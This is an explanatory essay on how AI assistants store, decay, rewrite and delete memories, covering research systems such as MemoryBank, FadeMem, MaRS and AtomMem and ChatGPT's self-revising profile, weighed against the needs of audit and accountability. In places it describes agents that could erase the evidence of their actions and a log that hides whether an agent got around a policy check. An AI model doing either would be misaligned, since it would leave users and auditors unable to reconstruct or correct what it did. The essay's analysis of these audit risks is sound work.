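# Who controls what an AI assistant remembers: self-chosen forgetting and outside demands for complete records

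## What an assistant's memory is made of and who can change it

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that write by predicting how a text continues. A language model on its own retains nothing between conversations, so the companies that sell assistants have added software that saves facts about a user and supplies them to the model later. This is mostly what people mean when they say an assistant remembers them. The same software drops, shortens and rewrites what it has saved, often without anyone checking the changes. Courts, regulators and injured people ask the companies for full records, while users often ask for deletion and privacy law often requires it. These demands frequently concern different copies of the same text.

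### Where one sentence can end up

Suppose a user who is asking about running shoes types "I was diagnosed with asthma". The sentence can end up in five places.

A user's mention of asthma goes first into the context window, the text a model can read at one time while producing an answer. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), a guide for the law firm ZwillGen, explains that the application typically sends the model the earlier conversation, or a summary of it, along with each new message. Ten messages later, the assistant still takes the asthma into account because it has just read about it again. A larger window lets the assistant reread more, but *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the window's contents still do not carry over automatically to later conversations.

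An assistant's persistent memory consists of notes, profiles or past chats that it stores between conversations and feeds back into later ones. A note such as "User has asthma" is a derived record, meaning a summary, profile entry or search index made from an original conversation. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into three operations. Formation, F(M, φ), takes the existing store M and new material φ and extracts candidate memories. Evolution, E, merges these into the store, resolves conflicts and discards whatever looks useless. Retrieval, R, selects a signal m that suits the task. The model acts on m without necessarily seeing all of M, so the asthma note can stay in the store for a year without affecting any answer.

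The third copy is the stored chat history, the transcript that the user can scroll back through. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says a chat is kept until the user deletes it or an employer's retention policy removes it. It is then permanently deleted within 30 days, unless it has been de-identified or must be kept for security or legal obligations. If the product and its settings let the assistant read old transcripts, they serve as persistent memory too. But the note and the transcript are still separate, and according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it.

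An assistant normally cannot read operator logs, which are records of inputs, outputs and actions that a company keeps for its own staff, for auditors or for courts. OpenAI may hold logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a deleted consumer chat from its back-end systems within 30 days, but if automated safety systems flag the chat, it keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

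That leaves the model weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Chatting almost never changes them. The asthma sentence can affect them only if the company later trains a model on users' chats, which both companies may do with consumer conversations, depending on the user's settings. Anthropic adds that deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but does not remove it from models already trained. Training on the sentence may leave some trace in the weights, but the assistant cannot look the sentence up there, and no one else can easily find it. In *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory research, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) rate external stores as the strongest form of memory for deletion logs and provenance (the recorded link from a memory to its source), and memory inside the model as the weakest.

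### Ways of forgetting

If the assistant recommends a smoky bar next spring, several quite different things may have happened to the asthma.

Perhaps the software just didn't retrieve the note, and a question about inhalers would bring it back. Or the system may have ranked it below newer notes, which took up the available space. Many systems have a decay policy, a rule by which stored memories lose priority or disappear. Lin and colleagues warn that policies based on how recently or how often a system used an entry can discard legitimate ones. Such a policy could easily discard a note about asthma, which a person may mention once but have for decades.

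Overwriting replaces an old entry with a new one, which is what a user wants after moving from Delhi to Chicago. It can also replace a correct entry with a wrong one. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the system concludes that the user no longer has the allergy. Unless the software keeps earlier versions, no record remains that would reveal the mistake.

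Summarising replaces a longer text with a shorter one. Compaction, which shortens a long session to fit the context window, often works this way. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) says that compression inevitably removes details that nobody can later recover from the summary. A summary can also make a claim sound more certain than it was. For example, "My doctor wonders about asthma" could become "has asthma". Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers tested the agent in a fresh one. The stored notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had, and when the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

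Hiding information suppresses its use without removing it, as ChatGPT's option "Don't mention this again" does. In *Superintelligent AI and the Right to Be Forgotten*, the legal scholar Chang (2026) proposes a stronger, legally required version called "functional forgetting", which would ban letting information influence outputs even where the system retains it. Deleting information removes one copy, but any others remain until someone deals with them too.

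All of these can look the same to the user, because the assistant stops bringing up asthma. The difference matters to anyone reconstructing events. The evidence still exists if the memory was hidden, down-ranked or not retrieved, but it may not if the memory was overwritten or deleted. If the memory was summarized, details missing from the summary can be recovered only if someone kept the original.

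### What it means for the system to choose

The phrase covers at least three arrangements, and they leave an investigator in very different positions.

The simplest way to remove material from an assistant's memory is for software to apply a rule that developers wrote. Anthropic introduced a feature that does this, context editing, in 2025. When a session nears the limit of the context window, the software clears old results from searches and other tools. Anyone who has the rule and a record of the session can work out what was removed.

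A policy can also come out of training. When developers reward a model for finishing tasks, it picks up habits of keeping and discarding information that happened to help. Nobody wrote this policy down, so an outsider has to infer it from the model's behaviour. Hu and colleagues list closer integration of memory with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) among the research frontiers.

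An assistant's memory also depends on the model's judgment at run time. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a directory of files that the model can create, read, update and delete between sessions. Whether "asthma" goes into a file, and whether it survives the next cleanup, depends on what the model produces from its instructions and the text in its context. Anyone who later asks why the line was removed has only the records that the surrounding software happened to save. Developers are still partly responsible when the model chooses what to delete, because they decided to supply the directory and the delete command.

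### Who else has a hand on it

The model can change memory but has no established interest of its own in the result. The other parties do have interests, and the developer has competing ones. Memory helps sell the product. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying, "The more you use it, the more useful it becomes". Developers also want logs to catch misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required the company, from June 9, 2026, to keep all prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days on every platform.

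That rule was a problem for many deploying organisations, the businesses that provide an assistant to their staff or customers, because they have confidentiality duties and want the developer to keep nothing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI was testing a system that would send the company a narrow safety signal while retaining no customer data. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Anthropic gave up the requirement less than three months after introducing it. The change came from paying customers, with no court or regulator involved.

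The same organisations want records for themselves. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log of every change to an agent's memory, including which agent and session made it. Organisations can return to an earlier version of the memory and redact content from its history. An outside auditor would want to know whether the log shows that something was redacted.

Users want the convenience of memory, but they also want to be able to retract what they have shared, and they have an interest in knowing what influences the advice they get. The Berkman Klein Center's *Your Chatbot has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* (2026) quotes Josh Joseph on the case of someone who mentions money worries in passing and weeks later asks for career advice. The chatbot favours better-paid jobs, and the user never learns why.

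Courts and regulators usually get involved after something has gone wrong. A retention demand is any outside requirement to keep records. A preservation order is a court's instruction to keep possible evidence that a company would otherwise delete. An erasure request is a person's request to have data about them deleted, often backed by law. All three can apply to the same chat within one legal system.

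### Auditability and accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Bovens defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the common use of the word to mean good conduct. Publishing information is not enough, because no forum has to examine it. It is hard to see how a language model could face consequences in this sense, so the actor will in practice be a company or a person.

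Accountability is the ability to judge conduct against rules and assign responsibility for it. A system is auditable if others can reconstruct what it did and on what basis. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that accountability is impossible without auditability. According to the paper, a defensible verdict has five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the record is trustworthy. Any of these can fail while the rest hold. In one example, an agent queries customer records and sends an email. The log shows both steps but omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier draft and that a human approved the second attempt, so an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules or got around them.

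They also prove that if a rule depends on some fact, and none of the relevant log entries contains that fact, the audit can only return "undecidable", not "complied" or "violated", however many events the log holds. Suppose a rule forbids the assistant from using health information to recommend products. If the log has every prompt and answer but doesn't list the memories that the software placed in the context window, it may be impossible to tell whether the asthma note influenced the choice of shoes.

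Nian and colleagues admit that the result is not deep, and their larger claim depends partly on how they define a verdict. Courts routinely decide cases on incomplete evidence. When a record is missing, the dispute shifts to who should bear the consequences of the gap. Such gaps are common. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) call accountability fragile because organisations rarely record their processes in a durable form that others can review.

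### Forgetting by default or keeping the record

The classic case for forgetting predates chatbots. Mayer-Schönberger (2007), in *Useful Void*, argued that for millennia people forgot by default and remembered with effort, and that cheap storage, easy retrieval and global access had reversed this. His book *Delete* (2009) develops the argument and, according to a review by the information studies scholar Blanchette, divides the harms of remembering by default into power and time. Institutions that hold records of people's pasts gain power over them, and people who expect to answer for every remark start censoring themselves. The harm related to time is that a constantly available past makes it harder to generalise and to act in the present, both of which forgetting helps people do.

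Mayer-Schönberger proposes putting an expiry date on each piece of information. Schneier summarised an early version of the proposal in *Teaching Computers How to Forget*. The law would require software makers to build in forgetting as the default, and someone who wanted to keep a photograph could set its expiry date 10,000 years ahead. Readers of Schneier's blog objected that people would click "do not forget" every time, and that historians would lose evidence. Blanchette also doubts the premise that digital information lasts, because files decay and formats become obsolete. He thinks the real obstacle to limits on personal data is how much money the data makes.

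None of this justifies assistants that prune their own notes. Mayer-Schönberger (2010) wanted individuals to choose how long their histories last, and to keep them if they liked. He says explicitly that expiry dates should make people think about forgetting, not hand the problem over to technology, as happens when an assistant silently drops the asthma note.

The case for complete records starts with people harmed by a system, who have to show what it did, usually with evidence held by the company that built or deployed it. If the system may discard that evidence at its own discretion, the party with the most to lose controls the proof, even if nobody intended that. This position can still allow records to be destroyed eventually. Blanchette notes that corporations are already subject to detailed rules on how long to preserve records and when to destroy them. The harder disagreement is over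 who sets the period, and whether they set it before anyone knows which records will matter.

"Perfect recall" can muddle this argument because it can refer to two different demands. DOC's *To grow, we must forget… but now AI remembers everything* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, writing of "systems that get to know you over your life", by which he means an assistant that recalls everything. An auditor or a plaintiff wants someone to hold a full record, and may not care whether the assistant can read it. With ChatGPT, there can already be a record without recall, or recall without a record. A temporary chat creates no memories, yet OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days. If a user deletes the asthma chat but overlooks the saved note, the assistant may still bring up the asthma a month later, after the transcript of what the user originally told it is gone.

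## Agents that decay and delete their own memories

An agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks over many steps, can accumulate thousands of memories. Researchers have built agents that remove some of their own memories. In some designs, developers write a formula that determines which memories to delete, while in others the model learns this through trial and reward.

### A forgetting curve in software

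Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, borrowed their decay policy from psychology. In the nineteenth century Hermann Ebbinghaus found that people lose newly learned material quickly at first and then more slowly, and that going over it again makes it last. The researchers built a version of this into a companion chatbot called SiliconFriend. Their stated reason was that a companion seems more natural if it forgets old details that rarely come up. The formula is

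R = e^(−t/S)

where R is retention, t is the time since the assistant last recalled the memory, and S is the memory's strength. S starts at 1 when the user first mentions something. Each time the assistant recalls the memory in a conversation, the software adds 1 to S and sets t back to zero, so a recall restarts the clock and also makes it run more slowly. "Recall" here means an automatic search. The software turns the current conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and fetches the stored items whose numbers are closest. Nobody has to judge that a memory matters.

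In MemoryBank, the system is more likely to forget a memory when R is low, but the paper specifies no cut-off or unit of time. If a developer counted in days and removed any memory once R fell below 0.1, each memory would last until t passed S × ln 10, or about 2.3 days for each unit of strength.

Suppose a user tells her assistant two things on the same day: that she is vegetarian, and that it has her approval to pay a new supplier $4,000. The assistant helps plan her dinners, so it recalls the food preference once a day for the next nine days. The payment goes through and nobody mentions it again. Retention of the approval is 0.37 after one day and 0.14 after two, and the software deletes it on the third. By day nine the preference has a strength of 10, so it would survive until day 32 even if she never discussed food again. The assistant would have to recall the approval 39 times before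 it could last 90 days without further use. If the software measured time in weeks instead of days, it would keep the approval for 16 days, but would still delete it long before the preference.

The decay formula tracks reuse value, which is how likely the assistant is to need a memory again. It doesn't track audit value, which is how much a memory would help someone reconstruct and judge what the assistant did. An approval to pay a supplier has high audit value but almost no reuse value once the payment is made. The same is true of a consent to share a file or an instruction to cancel a booking. If the supplier turns out to be a fraud, an auditor will want the approval rather than a record of what the user eats. Some memories, such as a food allergy, have both kinds of value, but the formula doesn't ensure that the two coincide.

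The bank's record of the payment shows only that the money moved, not that the user told the assistant to move it or what conditions she attached. The operator's logs might show this, if the company kept them long enough. The loss is serious when the assistant's memory was the only record connecting the payment to her instructions.

Forgetting by chance, as in the original design, is even harder to reconstruct. An agent could keep one approval and delete another from the same hour, and an investigator who knew the formula and every timestamp still couldn't tell whether the missing one had been deleted by chance. Zhong and colleagues call their model exploratory and highly simplified, which is fine for a companion chatbot but becomes a problem when developers apply the same idea to agents that spend money.

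### Who defines importance

Some rules are simpler than MemoryBank's and depend only on time. A first-in-first-out rule deletes the oldest memory regardless of use, so it would delete the approval and the food preference at about the same time, since both date from the same day. A least-recently-used rule deletes the memory that has gone longest without use, so it would delete the approval before a preference that comes up every day. More elaborate policies combine recency and frequency with a score for importance. That could preserve the approval, but only if the developers' definition of importance covers it.

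Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, define importance as a weighted sum:

I = α × relevance + β × f/(1 + f) + γ × recency

Relevance is the memory's similarity to the recent conversation, and f is how often the system has accessed it, with recent accesses counting for more. The fraction keeps heavy use from dominating the score: one access gives 0.5 and nine give 0.9. The three terms describe how useful the memory is likely to be in the current conversation, without accounting for what depended on it. Once the conversation moves away from the supplier, the memory of the approval scores close to zero.

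The score then determines how quickly a memory fades. A memory scoring 0.7 or above moves into a long-term layer, and one scoring below 0.3 drops into a short-term layer. Memories in between stay where they are, which stops them from flipping back and forth. Strength falls as exp(−λt^b), where λ shrinks as importance rises and b is 0.8 in the long-term layer and 1.2 in the short-term one. At zero importance, the half-life is 11.25 days in the long-term layer and about 5 days in the short-term layer. The system prunes memories that become too weak or go unused for too long. With the 0.1 cut-off from the earlier example, an approval in the short-term layer would last just under two weeks.

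FadeMem also has a language model compare each new memory with similar old ones. If the model labels the pair contradictory, the software weakens the older memory, and weakens it more the older it is. If one memory covers the other, the model merges them. Suppose that on Monday a user allows payments of up to $5,000, and on Friday she withdraws permission. The assistant should follow Friday's instruction. But a payment made on Wednesday was proper only because of Monday's permission, and the system now weakens the memory of that permission. In tests with planted conflicts, the model picked the right treatment for 66.2% of contradictions and 53.4% of overlaps.

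In a simulated month of conversations, FadeMem retained 82.1% of the facts the researchers classed as critical while using 55% of the storage. Mem0, an existing memory system, retained 78.4% with no reduction in storage. Mem0 presumably scored lower despite using more storage because the test counts a fact as retained only if the system can retrieve it, which is harder in a crowded store. An auditor who searched the database directly could still find a fact the system failed to retrieve.

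The critical facts in this test are things like the user's preferences and constraints, so the 82.1% is little evidence about one-off approvals. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from forgetting, because Wei and colleagues don't report a version that stops only the decay and keeps everything else. When they switched off merging, the score on questions that require combining several facts fell from 29.43 to 13.63. Removing the two layers cut it to 19.45.

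### A log entry for every deletion

Alqithami (2025), in *Forgetful but Faithful*, pays much more attention to audit. The design, called MaRS (Memory-Aware Retention Schema), gives each memory a type, a creation time, a cost in tokens (the word fragments that models process), a sensitivity score from 0 to 1, and its provenance. The whole store has a token budget. When a new memory takes the store over budget, a policy removes or condenses memories until the rest fit. Alqithami describes six policies and tests them with a simulation benchmark called FiFA (Forgetful but Faithful Agent):

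| Policy | How it frees space | Overall score | Goals completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Drop | Deletes at random | 0.635 | 7.8% |
| FIFO | Deletes the oldest memory | 0.602 | 6.1% |
| Priority Decay | Deletes what scores lowest on type, recency and frequency | 0.601 | 7.1% |
| LRU | Deletes what has gone longest without use | 0.590 | 5.8% |
| Hybrid | Deletes stale items, then summarises, then deletes low scorers | 0.589 | 6.9% |
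| Reflection-Summary | Replaces groups of related events with summaries | Not reported | Not reported |

MaRS forbids deleting anything that an active task depends on, so the payment approval is safe until the payment goes through. After that, its importance drops sharply. MaRS can also apply a privacy rule that ranks memories for removal by sensitivity × age × (1 − importance), and its classifiers look for financial and health information when they set sensitivity. If the approval had a sensitivity of 0.8 and an importance of 0.1, its removal score after 30 days would be 21.6. A food preference of the same age, with a sensitivity of 0.2 and an importance of 0.9, would score 0.6. The privacy rule is reasonable because financial details do more damage in a leak, but deleting the approval would also remove a record needed for an audit.

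MaRS improves on the two earlier systems by logging every insertion, access, summary and deletion. Each entry gives the operation, the policy and its settings, the figures behind the decision and a reason in plain language, such as low value combined with high sensitivity. To protect privacy, the entry leaves out the memory's text and includes a short hash, which is a code computed from the text. Nobody can read the original from the hash, but it can help check whether a copy that somebody produces matches the original. An auditor could learn that the assistant deleted something on 4 March, and why, without learning that it was permission to pay a supplier. If the user had saved her exact words, the auditor could check them against the hash.

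Provenance links are a limited safeguard. A MaRS summary links back to the memories it came from, but the summarising policy replaces those memories to save space, and a link can't restore a deleted memory. The design also has a rule against keeping a summary without the facts it depends on, which seems hard to apply in full alongside the summarising policy.

The FiFA benchmark covers 300 simulated runs, with ten repetitions of each combination of six policies and five budgets from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. The abstract gives the Hybrid policy the top score, about 0.911, but the results table puts it last of the five reported policies, at 0.589, and random deletion first. The table is safer to rely on because its overall scores follow from the component scores and the stated weights.

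Deleting at random probably isn't a good idea, though. Part of the overall score rewards using less computation, which favours simple policies. Another part measures how accurately agents refer to people and their preferences, but it counts only the references agents choose to make, so nearly every policy gets full marks. No policy completed even 8% of its goals. Random deletion also came first on coherence, and Alqithami suggests that it stops agents from repeatedly retrieving the same stale fragments. Giving more weight to finished tasks moves the elaborate policies up, but the results still don't show that careful forgetting beats careless forgetting. FiFA also never tests whether a person reading the log could reconstruct what an agent did, so its audit features are promising but untested.

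### Learning to delete

In all the systems described so far, developers wrote the main rule, even where a language model helped apply it. In Memory-R1, MemAct and AtomMem, changes to memory are instead actions that a model learns through reinforcement learning, with task success as the reward. MemAct, for example, lets the model prune its own context. Huo, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AtomMem* that tools like MemAct's still contain many of their designers' assumptions, and give their model only four basic operations: create, read, update and delete.

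During training, the model receives a question and then up to 200 documents, most of them irrelevant, in chunks. It can't go back to earlier chunks, so at each step it decides what to write, change, look up or delete in its memory. It also has a scratchpad that it sees at every step. At the end it answers from memory, and on these question-answering tasks it earns a reward only if its answer exactly matches the correct one. The model makes several attempts at each question, and the training process subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. If a quarter of the attempts succeed, each success gets a value of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempts more likely, including every memory operation.

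A pointless deletion in a successful attempt therefore gets as much credit as the note that contained the answer. Huo and colleagues acknowledge this and say nobody has a clear method for working out what each memory contributed.

Early in training, the model mostly read from memory and did little to maintain it. Later, it read much less and created, updated and deleted entries more often. Training raised the average score across all the benchmarks from 50.3 to 58.8, but a further test suggests that deletion contributed little. Disabling deletion lowered scores on three question-answering benchmarks by only 1.3, 0.2 and 0.9 points, whereas disabling updates lowered them by 6.4, 4.9 and 7.2. The researchers attribute this to the tasks, which involve collecting facts that don't conflict, so old entries do little harm. The model's instructions also required it to delete duplicates, so the habit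 came partly from its developers.

When the researchers limited the store to 20 entries and retrained the model, it updated and deleted entries more often and created fewer. Reads dropped almost to zero, then recovered slightly near the end. The researchers think the system discarded so much useful material early on that the model learned that reading the entries wasn't useful. But they had also changed the instructions to encourage deletion, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the limit from that of the instructions.

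Updates may matter more to an auditor than deletions. In one example from the paper, the model has found all the facts it needs, works out the answer and overwrites entries it no longer needs with the conclusion, which may erase some of the basis for that conclusion. A company could switch off deletion in a system like this without hurting performance much and still lose evidence through updates, unless the software kept earlier versions.

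### What the reward leaves out

AtomMem starts each task with an empty memory, and the model receives its reward when it answers. It is therefore never rewarded for keeping a record after it stops helping with the task, even if someone might need it a month later to check who approved a payment. In a store limited to 20 entries, that record also takes a place another memory could use. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the user wanted a memory kept or deleted.

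Hiding an approval earns no reward either, so this isn't evidence that models trained this way learn to hide things. Whether the approval stays in memory depends on habits the model picked up for other reasons, and those may change with the next round of training. Huo and colleagues found that changing the limit and the instructions was enough to change the pattern of deletion, so an auditor who had studied one version of the agent couldn't assume much about the next.

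Developers could add audit questions to the training, for example by ending some tasks with a question about who authorised a particular step. The model would probably get better at keeping the information those questions covered. But exact questions are hard to write in advance, and real disputes are often about something nobody thought to ask. A fixed rule that the agent may not delete or overwrite approvals is cruder but much easier to check. A person would still have to decide what counts as an approval, and could later be asked to defend that decision.

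### Does keeping everything make agents worse?

The best evidence for selective memory comes from *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), published in July 2026 at ACL, the main computational linguistics conference. The researchers tested three agents: one that answers clinicians' questions about patient records by writing code, one that plans a car's path, and one that identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. Each agent stored past tasks together with what it had done, and retrieved similar ones as examples to follow. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

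| What the agent stored | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a fixed starting set | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Whatever a language model approved | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Whatever matched the correct answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

All three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, though the difference was negligible for the network-attack agent. This is because when a new task resembles a stored one, the agent tends to produce a similar output, including any mistakes. It then stores the new mistake and may copy it in a later task.

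Deleting memories could improve accuracy further. One policy removed a memory if tasks that used it as an example had gone badly on average. When the researchers judged those tasks against correct answers, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer, accuracy rose from 38.89% to 42.65% on patient records and from 63.33% to 67.67% on network attacks. With a language model as the judge, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.67% to 53.08%, because the policy sometimes deleted good examples. A deployed agent usually has no answer key, and few companies will pay someone to check every task, so most agents would have something closer to the less reliable language model judge.

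These policies are also very poorly suited to investigating errors. If the agent gives a clinician a wrong figure from a patient's record, the best storage policy leaves that episode out because it failed. The deletion policy then removes past examples that led to failures. The agent is left with a collection of its successes, which is excellent material to imitate but doesn't help anyone find out what went wrong.

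But the study doesn't show that deleting the failures is necessary. In the driving tests, the researchers kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's past outputs with correct ones, and performance immediately improved. So at least part of the harm comes from the model reading bad examples, and the software could prevent that by never retrieving them. The results also concern worked examples, which agents imitate, and a stale fact about a user may not do the same kind of damage.

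This reply is stronger because storage is cheap. FadeMem limits its store to 1,500 memories, which at 500 characters each would take up less than a megabyte, smaller than most phone photos. Developers can rank old memories lower so that they rarely reach the model, or move them to an archive outside the assistant's working memory. The experiments suggest that this would barely reduce performance. In one of the patient-records tests, Xiong and colleagues deleted memories that the agent rarely retrieved, which cut the store from 1,012 records to 302, and accuracy barely changed (from 38.89% to 39.04%). Keeping those records but leaving them unread would probably have made no difference either. Alqithami found that raising the memory budget sixteenfold had no significant effect on any of FiFA's five component measures, probably because retrieval passes only a small part of the store to the model.

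Down-ranked memories stay in the store, so searches take longer and return more irrelevant material, and a low-ranked memory can resurface when a conversation happens to match it. Privacy is a stronger argument for real deletion, though these performance tests mostly don't measure it. A thief could still steal a down-ranked diagnosis, or a court could demand it, and a user who had asked the assistant to forget it would have good reason to feel misled.

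## ChatGPT's self-updating memory

OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's memory twice since it began testing the feature in February 2024. At first, users had a list of short notes that they could read and delete one by one. Since June 2026, OpenAI has been moving users to a profile that the software writes from their past chats and keeps revising in the background.

### From a list to a profile

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) introduced the original version of the memory feature. A user could tell ChatGPT to remember something or "let it pick up details itself". ChatGPT stored both kinds of memory as lines of text in a list, which OpenAI now calls saved memories. From September 2024, ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" notice when it changed the list, with a link to the entries. A user who saw a mistake could delete it immediately.

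In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a person's past conversations as well as their saved memories. In its notice, the company called the new material "insights ChatGPT gathers from past chats". Unlike a saved memory, these insights could change whenever ChatGPT updated what was most useful to remember. Users could switch the feature off.

ChatGPT started ordering its list of saved memories in October 2025. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is smarter now that it's learned to forget*, a topic a user hadn't raised for months moved down the list but stayed on it. Users could still search the list and move entries back up.

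OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced the current system on June 4, 2026, with paying users in the US getting it first. Dreaming is the company's name for a background process that reads many conversations and combines them into a single set of memories. OpenAI describes the 2025 feature as the first version of Dreaming, which never worked well enough without the saved list. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes the company's reasons for the change: saved memories often became stale, could contradict one another and relied on users to update them. That's believable, since few people go back to a settings page to correct an outdated note.

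### Who wrote the old list

The best available data suggest that ChatGPT already wrote most of the memory list in the 2024 version. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports instead that this version saved only what users explicitly told it to, which would mean users have lost control of a list they used to write themselves.

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The participants requested their ChatGPT data using their right of access under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it to the researchers. The data included 2,050 entries written by the saved-memory tool for 65 of the participants. For each entry, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "save" or "forget". They found a request for only 84 entries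 (4%), and ChatGPT created the other 96% without a detected request.

The 4% is approximate because a keyword search would miss "keep this in mind" and might count "save me some time" as a command. But users could have started half of the entries only if the search missed more than 900 requests. Everyone in the sample had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT, which makes them heavier users than most.

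The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label what the entries contained, and it found personal data in 28% of them. The share that meets the legal definition is probably far higher, because the GDPR counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data, which would cover most notes in someone's account. The 28% figure is closer to the share of entries with details like a name or an occupation. The labels are also rough, since the model agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on a sample of 100 entries.

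The model put 7% of the 2,050 entries, or about 143, in the GDPR's special categories, which include health and religion and get stricter protection. In 2024 OpenAI had said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. But even if all 84 detected requests had concerned something sensitive, roughly 60 sensitive entries would have had no detected request. OpenAI now warns on its help page that sensitive information "can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT".

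Most of what ChatGPT saved was accurate. GPT-4o classified 77% of entries as repeating or paraphrasing something the user had written, and another 14% as following logically from it. The remaining 9% had weak support or none, though some of these may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o wasn't given. In one case, a participant asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana.

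Dash and colleagues could check all this because the data exported from ChatGPT included the text of each memory the old tool saved and a link to the message that triggered it. An auditor would want this kind of provenance. Dreaming works outside any one conversation and combines material from many, so a sentence in the profile may not come from a single message. OpenAI describes no comparable record of sources for dreaming in its announcement or on its memory help page.

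### The trip to Singapore

OpenAI illustrates the problem of stale memory with a user who asks for takeaway restaurants that are still open. ChatGPT's outdated memory places the user in Singapore, where it is 5:19 on a Sunday morning, so it recommends 24-hour restaurants there. With dreaming, the memory "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip ends, and ChatGPT again suggests places near the user's home.

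The company has cut the computing power needed to serve free users by a factor of about five, which is why it can now offer them the feature. It discloses little else about how this works. It hasn't explained how often the process runs or what makes it drop a detail. It also hasn't said whether dreaming returns to the original chats each time or starts from its previous profile. If it starts from the profile, an early mistake could survive many revisions and influence later ones.

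Something similar may have happened under the older system. Dash and colleagues found that, on average, 70% of the words in a saved memory also appeared in the conversation where it was saved or in other memories made in that conversation. Adding memories from the user's earlier conversations raised this to 84%. They suggest that old memories may have shaped new ones, but adding more text would raise the overlap somewhat anyway.

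Changing the tense can also make a memory false. "You're going to Singapore in July" records a plan, whereas "You went to Singapore in July 2026" records a completed trip. Suppose the user's employer cancelled the trip in late June and the user never told ChatGPT. If dreaming relies only on the date, it will record a trip that never happened. If the user asks in September for help counting days spent abroad for a tax form, the total might include a week in Singapore. OpenAI hasn't explained whether dreaming looks for confirmation before it makes such a change.

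It's also unclear what happens to the earlier sentence. OpenAI lists version history as a control for saved memories on some plans and platforms, but not for the new profile. OpenAI keeps temporary logs of deleted saved memories, but a rewritten profile sentence may not count as one, so the logs may not include it. The company may keep older profiles internally, but it hasn't said so in its announcement or help page.

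The user can usually recover the underlying fact, because the chat about the trip stays in the history until someone deletes it. Recovering an earlier version of the profile is harder. If ChatGPT gave someone bad advice on August 3, the transcript would still contain the question and the answer, but dreaming might have revised the profile behind that answer several times since. Unless OpenAI has kept a copy of the August 3 profile and is willing to provide it, the user would need to have saved one at the time, before knowing it would matter.

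### What OpenAI tests

OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT's memory against three goals. The first is to carry forward useful context. For example, a test prompt might ask about accessories for "my photography setup", and the answer gets credit only if it fits the camera the user described in an earlier chat. The second is to follow preferences and constraints, such as suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. The third is to stay current, which OpenAI tests with prompts whose right answers change over time.

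The Decoder reports that the score for recalling facts rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% with the new system. The score for preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. The score for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%, so ChatGPT still failed about a quarter of the tests that most resemble the Singapore example. These improvements are large, but the company measured them itself.

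None of the three goals includes traceability. The tests score only ChatGPT's answers, so a system that overwrote its profile every night would score as well as one that kept each version with a date and links to the relevant chats. The reward used to train AtomMem didn't measure traceability either. OpenAI could add it without making answers worse, for example by storing old versions where the model doesn't read them. It could then test whether a user can find out what the profile contained on a given day.

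### What users can see

The memory summary is a page that shows users part of the profile, and they can type corrections into it. OpenAI calls it a "high-level view". It may omit details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. The company doesn't define "unsuitable". So a user who finds nothing about asthma in the summary can't conclude that ChatGPT has forgotten it. According to *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* in Tom's Guide, people can quickly spot a wrong fact they stated themselves, but a wrong assumption the system made about them is much harder to see and can affect every later answer.

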